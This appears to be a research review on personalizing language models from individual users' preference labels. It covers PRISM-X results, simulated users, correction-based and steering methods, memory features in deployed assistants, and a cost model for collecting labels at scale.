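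On average, the simulated users ranked the models much as the human participants did. Model strengths estimated from the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human results, but these correlations rest on only four models, two of which were clearly better than the others. The version that held its own conversations put all four models in the same order as the participants did. The version that read the participants' conversations swapped the personal and pooled models. A third version, in which GPT-4o began with the participant's real opening prompt, swapped the generic and prompted models.

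Predictions for individuals were much worse. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time after reading the participant's conversations and 32.3% after holding its own, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four models. It agreed with the participant about which of two models was better 61% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second.

The participants were not perfectly consistent either. They ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of rounds, even though they rated and ranked the same conversations within minutes. This figure is a useful benchmark for the simulation, but not a strict upper limit, because a good prediction of someone's underlying preference could match their ranking more often than their own noisy ratings do.

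Averages can be accurate even when individual predictions are poor, because errors in different directions cancel out. For example, when GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its prompt as best 45% of the time and the last model 7% of the time. People favoured each position between 23% and 29% of the time. The order was random, so this position bias favoured no model over the whole experiment, but it strongly affected GPT-4o's choice in any single round.

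The simulated users often chose general policy topics such as remote work or universal basic income, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. GPT-5.4 rated the simulated users' messages as less natural than the human ones (2.3 vs. 7.3 out of 10) and more sycophantic (3.4 vs. 1.2). The simulated users also resembled one another more than real people did. Testing a personalization method on them therefore covers a narrower range of users, topics and writing styles.

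These findings limit what we can conclude from earlier results with simulated users. Researchers can use simulated users to test whether a method recovers a taste they built in, and to help identify large differences between methods. But the benefit of personalization to real people depends on differences between individuals, which GPT-4o captured poorly. The high win rates of PReF and FSPO with simulated users therefore can't be taken as estimates of how often real users would prefer their answers. However, GPT-4o with a short profile is a fairly basic simulator, and newer models trained to imitate particular people may do better.

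P-DPO had done better in an earlier simulated test. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play 70 PRISM participants, and it preferred the answers from a version of P-DPO to a pooled model's 65% of the time. Real participants in PRISM-X ranked the personal model above the pooled one about 51% of the time. The simulated judge probably isn't the only reason for the gap, because simulated users in PRISM-X also found little difference between the two models. Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both models, and told GPT-4o which answers the participant had chosen on other turns. In a smaller test with 20 participants, the same version won only 51% of comparisons.

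### Does this mean that individual labels add little?

A large average benefit is unlikely for this method and these labels, since the upper end of the confidence interval is below three points out of 100. The result may not apply to personalization in general, because several features of the study could have made the benefit smaller than elsewhere.

The median participant had rated only 19 turns. By the earlier best-case calculation for base reward functions, even a rough estimate of ten weights takes about 40 separate comparisons. P-DPO's weights work differently, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the personal model's estimates of most participants' preferences were very uncertain. In Li and colleagues' test with Reddit summaries, annotators supplied an average of 2,330 comparisons each. A shortage of labels may not fully explain the result, though, because Eldagla and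 colleagues found no benefit from personal weights even for people with at least 200 preference pairs.

The age of the labels could also have hidden a benefit of personalization, because old labels may hurt a personal model more than a pooled one. Suppose that over two years some people come to like shorter answers and others come to like longer ones. Those changes cancel out in the pooled data, so the pooled model remains about right on average, but each personal model would still fit its user's old taste.

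The answers also left little room for personal taste to matter. Replies were short in both PRISM and PRISM-X, so someone who likes long explanations with worked examples could not express that preference in their labels or benefit from it in the test. Zhang and colleagues also found that different models tend to express similar values. With longer and more varied answers, the same number of labels might reveal more about each user, and a personalized model would have more ways to use them.

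The effect of model size on the result is less clear. An 8B model has many general weaknesses, and pooled labels can correct those for everyone. A stronger model would have fewer, so personal taste might account for more of the remaining differences. It might also follow written instructions better, which would leave less for individual labels to add. In PRISM-X, the 70B prompted model scored six points lower than the 8B one, but Kirk and colleagues had not optimized its prompts. They caution that their prompting results may not apply to the strongest models.

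PRISM-X tested only one way of using individual labels, with one group of settings. Half of each training penalty went to the generic soft tokens, and the model made a single pass through the data. Other settings might make better use of the same labels. But *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* tested a very different method on PRISM and also found little benefit. The method adjusts the model's internal activity while it generates text, without training it. Adjustments fitted to individual users predicted preferences best, but the sample was only 197 and their advantage was within sampling error.

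Another possible explanation is that the pooled model inferred some of each participant's tastes from their questions, especially if they returned to the same subjects after two years. This would give developers a reason to collect fewer individual labels, because every user supplies prompts anyway.

The average gain can also be close to zero when a few people gain a lot. If one participant in 20 preferred the personal model by 20 points and the rest were indifferent, the average gain would be one point. Each participant completed only four rounds, which is too few to identify such people reliably.

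PRISM-X also can't show how many labels a user should give, because it did not vary the number. It compared a model that used a participant's own labels with one that treated everyone alike, so it measured only one point on the learning curve. To measure more of the curve, a study could train on a randomly chosen number of labels from each person, such as 5, 20 or 100, and then have everyone compare the resulting models blind. With PRISM-X's design and the same variation in ratings, a study would need about 900 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.46 points, and about 7,600 to detect a half-point gain from additional labels.

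## Can other information about a user replace labels?

A single sentence from a user, such as "keep it short and skip the warnings", might reveal as much about their preferences as all of a PRISM participant's ratings. Users also reveal them when they ask a chatbot to redo an answer, and a language model can guess some preferences from a person's age or job. These sources differ in how much work they require from the user and in what they can reveal.

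| Source | What the user does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Explains what they want and why | The reasons behind a choice, if the user can put them into words |
| Follow-up messages | Nothing beyond ordinary use | What was wrong with an answer, if the user bothers to say so |
| A description of the user | Fills in a short profile | What similar people tend to want |
| Label propagation | Labels up to 500 pairs | Only what those pairs reveal, applied to many more |

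### Explaining a few choices

Asking users to explain a choice takes longer than just recording it, but one explanation can rule out many possible reasons for the choice. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) tested this on the behaviour of simulated agents rather than on chatbot answers. The 21 participants watched an agent gather apples in a small grid of four orchards, one of which belonged to the agent, and judged whether it treated its neighbours with respect.

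1. The system sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes into groups and shows one from each. The participant explains in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully.
2. GPT-4 Turbo guesses what the participant is basing these judgements on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things to consider, such as whether the agent picks up garbage. The participant responds and can revise the earlier explanations.
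3. The explanations go into a language model's prompt, and this model judges new episodes. The system then asks the participant to explain the episode about which the model is least certain.

Each participant then labelled 50 episodes. Blair and colleagues used 30 of these to train small neural networks for comparison and the other 20 to test every method. In a second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident should stay on course or swerve.

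| Method | Respect | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with guided reflection | 68% (4 examples) | 65% (6 examples) |
| First explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Individual network, 30 labels | 59% | 79% from listed features, 67% from images |
| Collective network, everyone's labels | 48% (630 labels) | 77% from either (270 labels) |

The figures for respect weight respectful and disrespectful episodes equally, so guessing scores 50%. Four explained examples beat both 30 of the participant's own labels and 630 labels from all participants. Participants had very different ideas of respect. They used 12 criteria between them, and only two participants used the same set.

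People agreed more about the driving dilemmas, where the collective network beat the explained examples by 12 points. The collective network also beat the individual networks on image inputs, because 30 labels are too few to learn both what an image contains and what one person thinks of it.

The first study understates how useful labels are, for two reasons. Participants agreed with one another more often than chance, so a collective model that had learned the majority's view would have scored above 50%. The networks also started without the knowledge of orchards and respect that the language model had. A fairer test would have put the 30 labels in the language model's prompt.

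The nine-point gain from reflection is also hard to interpret, because many participants changed their idea of respect during the dialogue and labelled the test episodes afterwards. The version given only their first explanations therefore predicted some participants' labels from definitions they had since revised.

The dialogue also didn't save time. It took 16 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 episodes took less than 14. A short profile is much quicker to write, but in PRISM-X the model with a profile in its prompt did worse than the generic model.

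### Learning from corrections

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), a method that turns users' follow-up messages into training data. For example, a user might ask for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?", get "YES, water is wet," and reply, "I said YES or NO only." SDPO relies on the fact that language models usually answer better once such a complaint is in the prompt.

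SDPO gives the same model the original question again, with the user's follow-up added as a hint. It doesn't generate a new answer. It calculates how probable each word of the old answer has become, and the training signal for each word is

log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it).

If "water" had a 40% probability before the complaint and 1% after it, the signal is ln(0.01/0.40), or about −3.7, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. The signal for "YES" would be close to zero or positive. One follow-up can show which part of an answer was wrong, while a preference label only ranks whole answers. If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

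Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 exchanges. On AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, the win rate of an 8B model rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Users' follow-up messages evidently contain usable information, but this experiment pooled everyone's conversations to improve one model for all users.

The team tested personalization only with simulated users. In one test, a language model played a user who likes concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and also judged the results. After 50 exchanges, this simulated user preferred the personalized model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. When the team reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the personalized model soon adapted. PRISM-X had to rely on two-year-old preferences, which a system that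 keeps learning in this way could avoid.

However, the original model did about as well when its prompt contained the simulated user's full description. Someone with such simple tastes could write one instruction and skip the 50 exchanges. Follow-ups should help more with tastes that people notice only when an answer goes against them, but this test didn't include any such tastes.

Real users also give less feedback. The 14,000 conversations came from about 3% of a larger set, selected for signs of feedback such as corrections and complaints. At that rate, a user would need roughly 500 conversations to produce 50 such exchanges. Training on unselected conversations still helped, but raised the AlpacaEval win rate only to 50.7%.

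Unlike SDPO, which changes the language model's parameters, *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only the model's internal activity as it writes. For each past conversation, the method subtracts the numbers that represent the first reply inside the model from those for a reply written after the user's feedback. The difference is the direction in which the user pushed the answer. A single difference may reflect only a corrected fact or a new topic, but averaging over many conversations should cancel these out and leave whatever the user keeps asking for. Whenever the user asks something new, the system adds a small multiple of this average, called the user's steering vector, to the model's internal activity.

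Wang and colleagues had a language model play 40 users, based on public LinkedIn profiles, in 60 four-round conversations each. Another language model, which was given the profiles, then compared answers on new topics. With an 8B model, the best version of UPSHIFT scored about 240 Elo points higher than the unadjusted model, equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons.

Much of that gain may not come from personalization. For five of the users, the team also tried steering vectors taken from other users. Across two model sizes, the user's own vector scored 32 to 105 points higher, which corresponds to winning only 55 to 65% of comparisons. Another user's vector would therefore probably give more than half of the improvement, perhaps because most of the simulated users wanted similar changes. A single vector also can't represent preferences that depend on the question, and a developer has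 to recompute it whenever the model changes.

Learning from follow-ups, like learning from labels, can reinforce flattery. Both teams warn that a model could also learn unsafe behaviour from follow-ups.

### Guessing before the first choice

A new user has given neither labels nor corrections, so the system needs a starting guess. In the calculation with six base reward functions, this guess was a weight of zero for each function. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets a better guess by prompting a language model to predict what the user wants.

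The tests used seven datasets of choices between products or ways to travel, not between chatbot answers. One profile describes a woman aged 39 to 54 with a middle income who commutes second class in Switzerland. The weights on time and price have no natural unit, so the system prompts the language model to estimate how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. If the estimate is 30, the system treats each extra minute as equivalent to paying half a franc more. It centres a prior on these estimates and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice she makes.

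The table shows how often each method predicted choices by 100 test users per dataset before seeing any of that user's choices.

| Choice | No information | Language model, task only | Language model, task and user | Other people's choices and user details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London travel | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
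| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

With details about the user, the language model's guess scored 5 to 40 points higher than the uninformed start. The largest gains somewhat overstate the benefit of those details, because the uninformed start did worse than random guessing on both travel datasets.

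Most of the benefit came from general knowledge of the task, such as knowing that people dislike long and expensive journeys. Details about the user helped on the travel and beer datasets, where profiles included whether someone owned a car or what beer they usually drank, but slightly lowered accuracy on the other four. A chatbot user's age and job are probably even less useful for predicting whether they like bullet points.

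The advantage also shrank quickly as users made choices. On London travel, electric cars and beer, the uninformed start caught up in accuracy after a single choice. On Chinese cars, the lead fell to between one and three points. It lasted on the other three datasets, but was only two to four points. The language model's guess can therefore replace the first label or two, but not the dozens that most personalization methods use.

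Other people's choices were a better starting point than the language model's guess on every dataset. The guess was about as good as a survey of 6 to 40 people when judged by the probabilities it assigned to users' choices. When judged by accuracy, it matched a survey of about six people at most, except on the beer dataset, where it matched one of about 65. The guess could help the first users of a new product, but an established chatbot can learn its starting point from thousands of existing users.

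### Turning 500 labels into 50,000

Retraining a language model on someone's preferences usually takes thousands of labeled pairs. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) collect up to 500 labels from people and use a simple classifier to generate the rest.

When a language model processes a response, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers. Galatolo and Beloucif take these numbers from layers near the middle of the model and train a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights so that preferred responses get higher totals. The trained probe then scores both responses in each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. Galatolo and Beloucif then train the language model on these pairs with DPO or a similar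 method.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the probe matched only 57 to 62% of the human labels, although human annotators agreed with one another only about 63% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif found that this method still beat DPO on the 500 human labels alone for four of five models, as judged by a language model. With the largest, a 14B model, it won 47% of comparisons, lost 29% and tied the rest.

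Training directly on human labels began to outperform the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. The earlier formula for careless answers gives a similar figure. If 40% of labels are wrong, each carries (1 − 0.8)², or 4%, of the information in a correct one, so 50,000 of them carry about as much information as 2,000 correct labels. The match may be partly coincidence, because the formula assumes random errors, while a probe makes the same mistake on similar pairs.

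Galatolo and Beloucif have communities in mind, and a community can manage 500 labels, but most individuals can't. Even the paid annotators in Community Alignment typically made far fewer choices. Using fewer labels loses much of the benefit, because results began to improve only after about 100 labels and kept improving up to 500. The additional 50,000 labels also contain no new information about the person, so if the original 500 reveal nothing about a user's taste in humour, the probe can't add it.

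Galatolo and Beloucif also found a possible reason why individual tastes are hard to detect in finished models. In a small pretrained model, the preferred and rejected responses from PRISM had clearly different average representations. After the standard training that turns such a model into an assistant, the difference was much smaller or absent. This reduction may also have contributed to the null result of Reward Basis Decomposition.

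### What deployed assistants use in late 2026

The best-known assistants personalize mainly from what users write. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) presents two methods, custom instructions and memory. Custom instructions apply to every chat and can contain up to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans or 5,000 on the others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that users can also ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. These settings resemble the user weights in PReF, but users choose them directly, while PReF infers its weights from users' comparisons. Choosing settings takes seconds, but it works only for qualities that OpenAI lists and that users know they care about.

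Memory features require even less effort from users. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can correct what ChatGPT remembers and mark a source as irrelevant to an answer. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar feature that saves topics during a conversation, including how the user likes to communicate. Neither company's documentation gives figures on how much memory improves answers.

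By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive information such as a user's health, politics or religious beliefs. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will remember for meal plans if the user turns on sensitive topics. Under the default setting, Claude also wouldn't save that a grieving user is religious. A system could still learn from preference labels that this user likes replies about faith, even if the user never mentions religion. That could make its replies more helpful, but the system would also be inferring something the user may not have wanted to share.

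Companies collect ratings and preference labels, but they describe them as a way to improve their models in general. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when someone gives an answer a thumbs up or down, the whole conversation may be used for training, even if that person has otherwise opted out of training. A thumbs up rates only one answer, so it doesn't produce a preference pair. Google sometimes shows AI Studio users two responses and asks which they prefer, to learn which outputs people find most helpful. ChatGPT has asked similar questions. OpenAI's list of sources for memory doesn't include ratings or side-by-side choices, although both could in principle help personalize answers for the users who gave them.

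Some users dislike being asked which of two answers they prefer. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Stupid Feature*, one user complained of having to choose when neither answer was any good. In another post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user objected to testing the product for free and reported deleting the chat whenever the question appeared, so a method that needs 15 comparisons from each user would get none from this person.

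## What would individual labels cost across a large user base?

A request for 15 comparisons takes up little of one person's day, but a large service would have to make it of every user. The total cost over a period such as a year is

total = S + U × n × t × v + U × k × t × v + U × c

- S is the cost of the shared dataset, from which the developer learns how tastes vary.
- U is the number of users.
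- n is the number of labels each user gives at the start.
- t is the time one label takes, in hours.
- v is the value of an hour of the user's time. For a paid annotator, this is the wage.
- k is the number of labels each user gives later in the period because their tastes have changed.
- c is the cost of computation and storage for one user.

The cost per user is the total divided by U, or S/U + (n + k) × t × v + c. Only the first term shrinks as the number of users grows.

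### How long does one label take?

PRISM-X provides a low estimate of the cost. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 participants £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, and collected 67,821 judgements, or about 128 per participant. Each judgement therefore took about 24 seconds and cost about £0.08.

Most of those judgements, though, were further ratings of a conversation the participant had already judged. Participants made about eight per conversation, because they rated separately how much they liked it, how engaging it was and how personalized it seemed. Someone who has just read a conversation needs only a few seconds for the second and third ratings. If we count only the preference pairs in the final rankings, each participant supplied 24, or one every 2 minutes and 10 seconds, including the time spent chatting and answering survey questions.

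Kirk and colleagues paid participants in the original PRISM study £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, including the opening survey. They collected about 46 ratings per person, or one every 92 seconds, at £0.23 each. If those ratings are converted to about 40 preference pairs, each pair took 1 minute 45 seconds and cost £0.26. The 70 minutes also included thinking of prompts, waiting for replies and commenting on each conversation. A user who labels answers to real requests would write the prompts anyway.

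Labeling time also depends on the length of the answers. At 240 words a minute, reading two 50-word replies like PRISM's takes 25 seconds, and reading two 300-word answers takes two and a half minutes. So 24 seconds is plausible for very short answers, but two minutes is more realistic for ordinary ones.

The value of time is just as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues hired Community Alignment's annotators through a data-labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At those rates, a two-minute comparison would cost $0.93 to $3.00. At PRISM-X's rate of £12 an hour, about $16, it would cost $0.53.

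### From a thousand users to a billion

The table uses PRISM-X's wage and shows what the initial labels (n) would cost if the developer paid for them.

| Labels per user | Time per label | Minutes per person | One thousand users | One million users | One billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 seconds | 2 | 33 hours, £400 | 33,000 hours, £400,000 | 33 million hours, £400 million |
| 10 | 24 seconds | 4 | 67 hours, £800 | 67,000 hours, £800,000 | 67 million hours, £800 million |
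| 50 | 24 seconds | 20 | 333 hours, £4,000 | 333,000 hours, £4 million | 333 million hours, £4 billion |
| 200 | 24 seconds | 80 | 1,333 hours, £16,000 | 1.3 million hours, £16 million | 1.3 billion hours, £16 billion |
| 5 | 2 minutes | 10 | 167 hours, £2,000 | 167,000 hours, £2 million | 167 million hours, £2 billion |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 20 | 333 hours, £4,000 | 333,000 hours, £4 million | 333 million hours, £4 billion |
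| 50 | 2 minutes | 100 | 1,667 hours, £20,000 | 1.7 million hours, £20 million | 1.7 billion hours, £20 billion |
| 200 | 2 minutes | 400 | 6,667 hours, £80,000 | 6.7 million hours, £80 million | 6.7 billion hours, £80 billion |

Ten labels at two minutes each take a user 20 minutes, the same as 50 labels at 24 seconds each. A method that halves the number of labels therefore saves no time if each comparison takes twice as long to judge. This could well happen, because the most informative comparisons are often between answers that the user finds hard to separate. Papers on choosing better questions usually count labels rather than the time users spend on them.

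The shared dataset costs little by comparison. At two minutes each, Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons would take about 7,800 hours and cost between $218,000 and $700,000 in wages. The true cost was probably higher because every annotator first completed ten practice tasks, auditors read samples of their written explanations, and Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. They also paid for professional translation of 1,146 prompts.

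For a service with a thousand users, those wages come to $218 to $700 per user, so it makes sense to start from a public dataset. With a million users they fall to between 22 and 70 cents each, and with a billion to less than a tenth of a cent. At that scale, sparing each user one two-minute label saves time worth £400 million. If hundreds of datasets the size of Community Alignment together reduced n by one, the time saved would still be worth more than the datasets cost.

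### Labels that nobody pays for

Most users would give their labels for free while using the chatbot, so there would be no wages to pay, but labeling would still take their time. They would have written the prompt and read one answer anyway, so the added work is reading a second answer and choosing between the two. Reading a 300-word answer takes about 75 seconds.

Signals that take users no effort are a poor substitute for explicit choices. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues recorded which of four models each participant spoke to first and how much they wrote to each one. These signals matched participants' explicit choices of favourite only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

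Many users will also ignore requests to compare two answers. If a user responds to one request in ten, a system must make 100 requests to collect ten labels, and 90 of those requests will have shown the user an unwanted second answer. Public preference datasets can't be used to measure the response rate because they include only people who responded. Chatbot Arena, for instance, averages fewer than three votes per voter, but that average excludes visitors who never voted.

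Even paid participants often don't come back. PRISM-X brought back 530 of the original 1,500 participants, or 35%. People aged 55 or over made up 26% of those who returned, compared with 20% of the original group, while the share aged 18 to 24 fell from 20% to 15%. The balance of men and women hardly changed.

In Community Alignment, older people were harder to recruit. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the labelling software that staff had to help them over live video calls, and their work was often late or incomplete. Zhang and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the annotators in India were men. Participation evidently depends on the task's design as well as people's willingness. Neither study shows who would answer an unpaid question in the middle of a conversation.

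When few users provide labels, both the total labeling effort and the total benefit fall. Users who never label anything get a model built around the tastes of those who do, and the shared functions may fit them badly if the two groups differ.

### Changing tastes as a recurring cost

The k term covers labels that replace outdated ones. Almost all PRISM-X participants still endorsed their two-year-old descriptions of a good assistant, so k may be small for many people. When tastes change, the labeling time depends on how much the system has to relearn. In the best case calculated earlier, a rough estimate of six user weights takes 24 comparisons, or four per weight. At two minutes per comparison, relearning all six weights takes 48 minutes and relearning one takes eight.

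*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a way to forget only what has changed. The system chooses one of several finished answers, shows it to the user and receives a rating for that answer alone. Each rating takes little effort because the user has no second answer to read.

Like PReF, the system keeps a table of the information it has collected and uses it to calculate how uncertain each prediction is. Normally, this uncertainty can only fall. If a user who liked short answers starts to want long ones, the calculated uncertainty stays low, so the system is unlikely to try anything else. The usual remedy is to discard or discount old data, but that also erases information about the user's taste for formality, which hasn't changed.

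PEARL first keeps a running average, ε, of how wrong its predictions are for each user. After every rating it updates the average:

new ε = 0.3 × old ε + 0.7 × latest error.

If the average error was 0.10 and the latest prediction is off by 0.60, ε jumps to 0.45. The system picks the answer with the highest value of

predicted rating + γ × ε × uncertainty,

where γ is a constant. It therefore sticks to its best guess for users it predicts well, and experiments with users it has begun to misjudge. Second, when an error is larger than the user's average, PEARL adds uncertainty back, but only for the combination of features in the answer that caused the surprise. A surprise about a long answer should leave the estimate for formality mostly intact. A cap prevents the uncertainty from exceeding its level before any data arrived.

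If tastes change in only s of d directions, discounting all d adds about d/s times as much uncertainty as necessary. PEARL's network uses 128 directions, so if tastes change in five of them, discounting all 128 adds roughly 25 times as much as necessary.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the method by training it on PRISM ratings and then inverting some users' ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating, from 0 to 1, of the answers each system chose by the end.

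| Users whose ratings were inverted | PEARL | Always choosing the best guess, with updates | No updates | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

The clearest result is that an outdated profile can be worse than none. When three quarters of the users' preferences were inverted, the system that never updated did worse than random choice. PEARL lost almost nothing when tastes were stable, and when half the users had changed, it beat the best method that forgets uniformly by 2 points.

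The evidence for selective forgetting is weaker. Without that component, PEARL scored 2.5 points lower when half the users changed abruptly. When 75% of users changed gradually and then settled, the component added only 0.2 points. The inversion also reverses all of a user's preferences, including any preference for accurate answers over inaccurate ones. The test therefore included no users who changed their mind about length but kept their taste for formality, which is the case that motivates the method.

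The results also don't establish a low value for k. After filtering, users had only about 3.3 interactions each, so the experiment replayed those interactions ten times. After the first pass, PEARL trailed the simpler updating system by 1.3 points when 25% of users were inverted and matched it when 50% were. A real user would have to supply new ratings instead of having old ones replayed.

### Storage and computation

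The remaining term, c, depends on what the system stores for each user. These sizes assume an 8B model that represents each token as 4,096 numbers, like the one in PRISM-X.

| Stored for each user | Size per user | One billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Ten user weights | 40 bytes | 40 gigabytes |
| PEARL's 32 learned numbers and 8 stated preferences | 160 bytes | 160 gigabytes |
| Written profile of 581 tokens | about 2.3 kilobytes | 2.3 terabytes |
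| Soft prompt of ten tokens | 82 kilobytes | 82 terabytes |
| Small adapter | 6.8 megabytes | 6,800 terabytes |

An adapter is a set of changes to the language model's parameters. LoRA, a common method, keeps the adapter small by representing the change to each large table of parameters as the product of two thin tables. The adapter here changes two tables in each of the model's 32 layers, using thin tables eight numbers wide, for a total of 3.4 million numbers. PRISM-X's personal model needs only about ten weights per user, from which it can rebuild the soft prompt.

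Gârbacea suggests putting information about users in the prompt where storing separate parameters for each of them is infeasible. Disk space alone is unlikely to make storage infeasible. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the adapter costs about a sixth of a cent per user per year. A single 24-second label at PRISM-X's wage costs as much as about 65 years of that storage. Adapters are more expensive to use, because a server that handles 100 users at once needs 100 of them in fast memory. Labels are the main expense, and an adapter is likely to need more of them than a few user weights do, because it has millions of numbers to fit.

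A written profile takes little storage, but the model has to process it with every request. PRISM-X's fuller profiles averaged 581 tokens, compared with ten for the soft prompt. For someone who makes ten requests a day, the difference is about 2.1 million tokens a year, or 21 cents at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens.

PEARL's selection model has about 100,000 parameters and runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but it needs several finished answers to choose from. Writing three extra 400-token answers for each of those ten daily requests would add 4.4 million tokens a year. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, they would cost $4.40, nearly as much as ten two-minute labels.

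### How much benefit would justify the labels?

For a large service with cheap storage, labels are worth collecting if the benefit to each user exceeds (n + k) × t × v. The table assumes two minutes per label, a profile that lasts a year, and no repeated labelling. The last two columns express the benefit as time saved, so they don't depend on what an hour is worth.

| Labels | Benefit needed per week at £12 an hour | Time saved per request, ten requests a day | Time saved per request, one request a week |
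|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4p | 0.2 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 8p | 0.3 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 50 | 38p | 1.6 seconds | 1.9 minutes |
| 200 | £1.54 | 6.6 seconds | 7.7 minutes |

At 24 seconds per label, every figure is a fifth as large. If the profile lasts only six months, every figure doubles.

Frequent users can recover the cost of even 200 labels through small improvements, but occasional users may never recover the cost of 50. PRISM-X participants bid ten cents a week more for the personal model than for the pooled one. If the difference is real, it would cover about ten two-minute labels a year. The personal model learned from a PRISM session that cost £10.50 per person, which would take about 140 weeks to repay at ten cents a week. However, the same session also supplied the labels for the pooled model, which benefits everyone.

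We can also estimate the benefit by counting improved answers. Suppose that personalization raises the reward model's accuracy by one percentage point, about the gain that Meta Reward Modeling achieved on PRISM, and that each point leads to one better answer in 100. Someone who makes ten requests a day would get about 37 better answers a year. Over that year, ten two-minute labels would be worth the user's time if each better answer were worth at least 33 seconds to them. With 200 labels, each better answer would have to be worth at least 11 minutes. This estimate may be optimistic, since more accurate reward models don't reliably lead to better answers.

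A developer also has to decide when to stop asking a user for labels, because later labels add less than earlier ones. In the best-case calculation for six weights, the first ten labels raised the share of pairs ranked the way the user leans from 50% to 68%, while the last 76 of 100 raised it only from 75% to 85%. For a user who makes ten requests a day, each of the first ten labels recovers the time spent on it within a year if a better answer is worth about two seconds to the user. For the last 76, a better answer would have to be worth 25 seconds. For someone who makes one request a week, a better answer would have to be worth about two minutes for the first ten labels and half an hour for the last 76.
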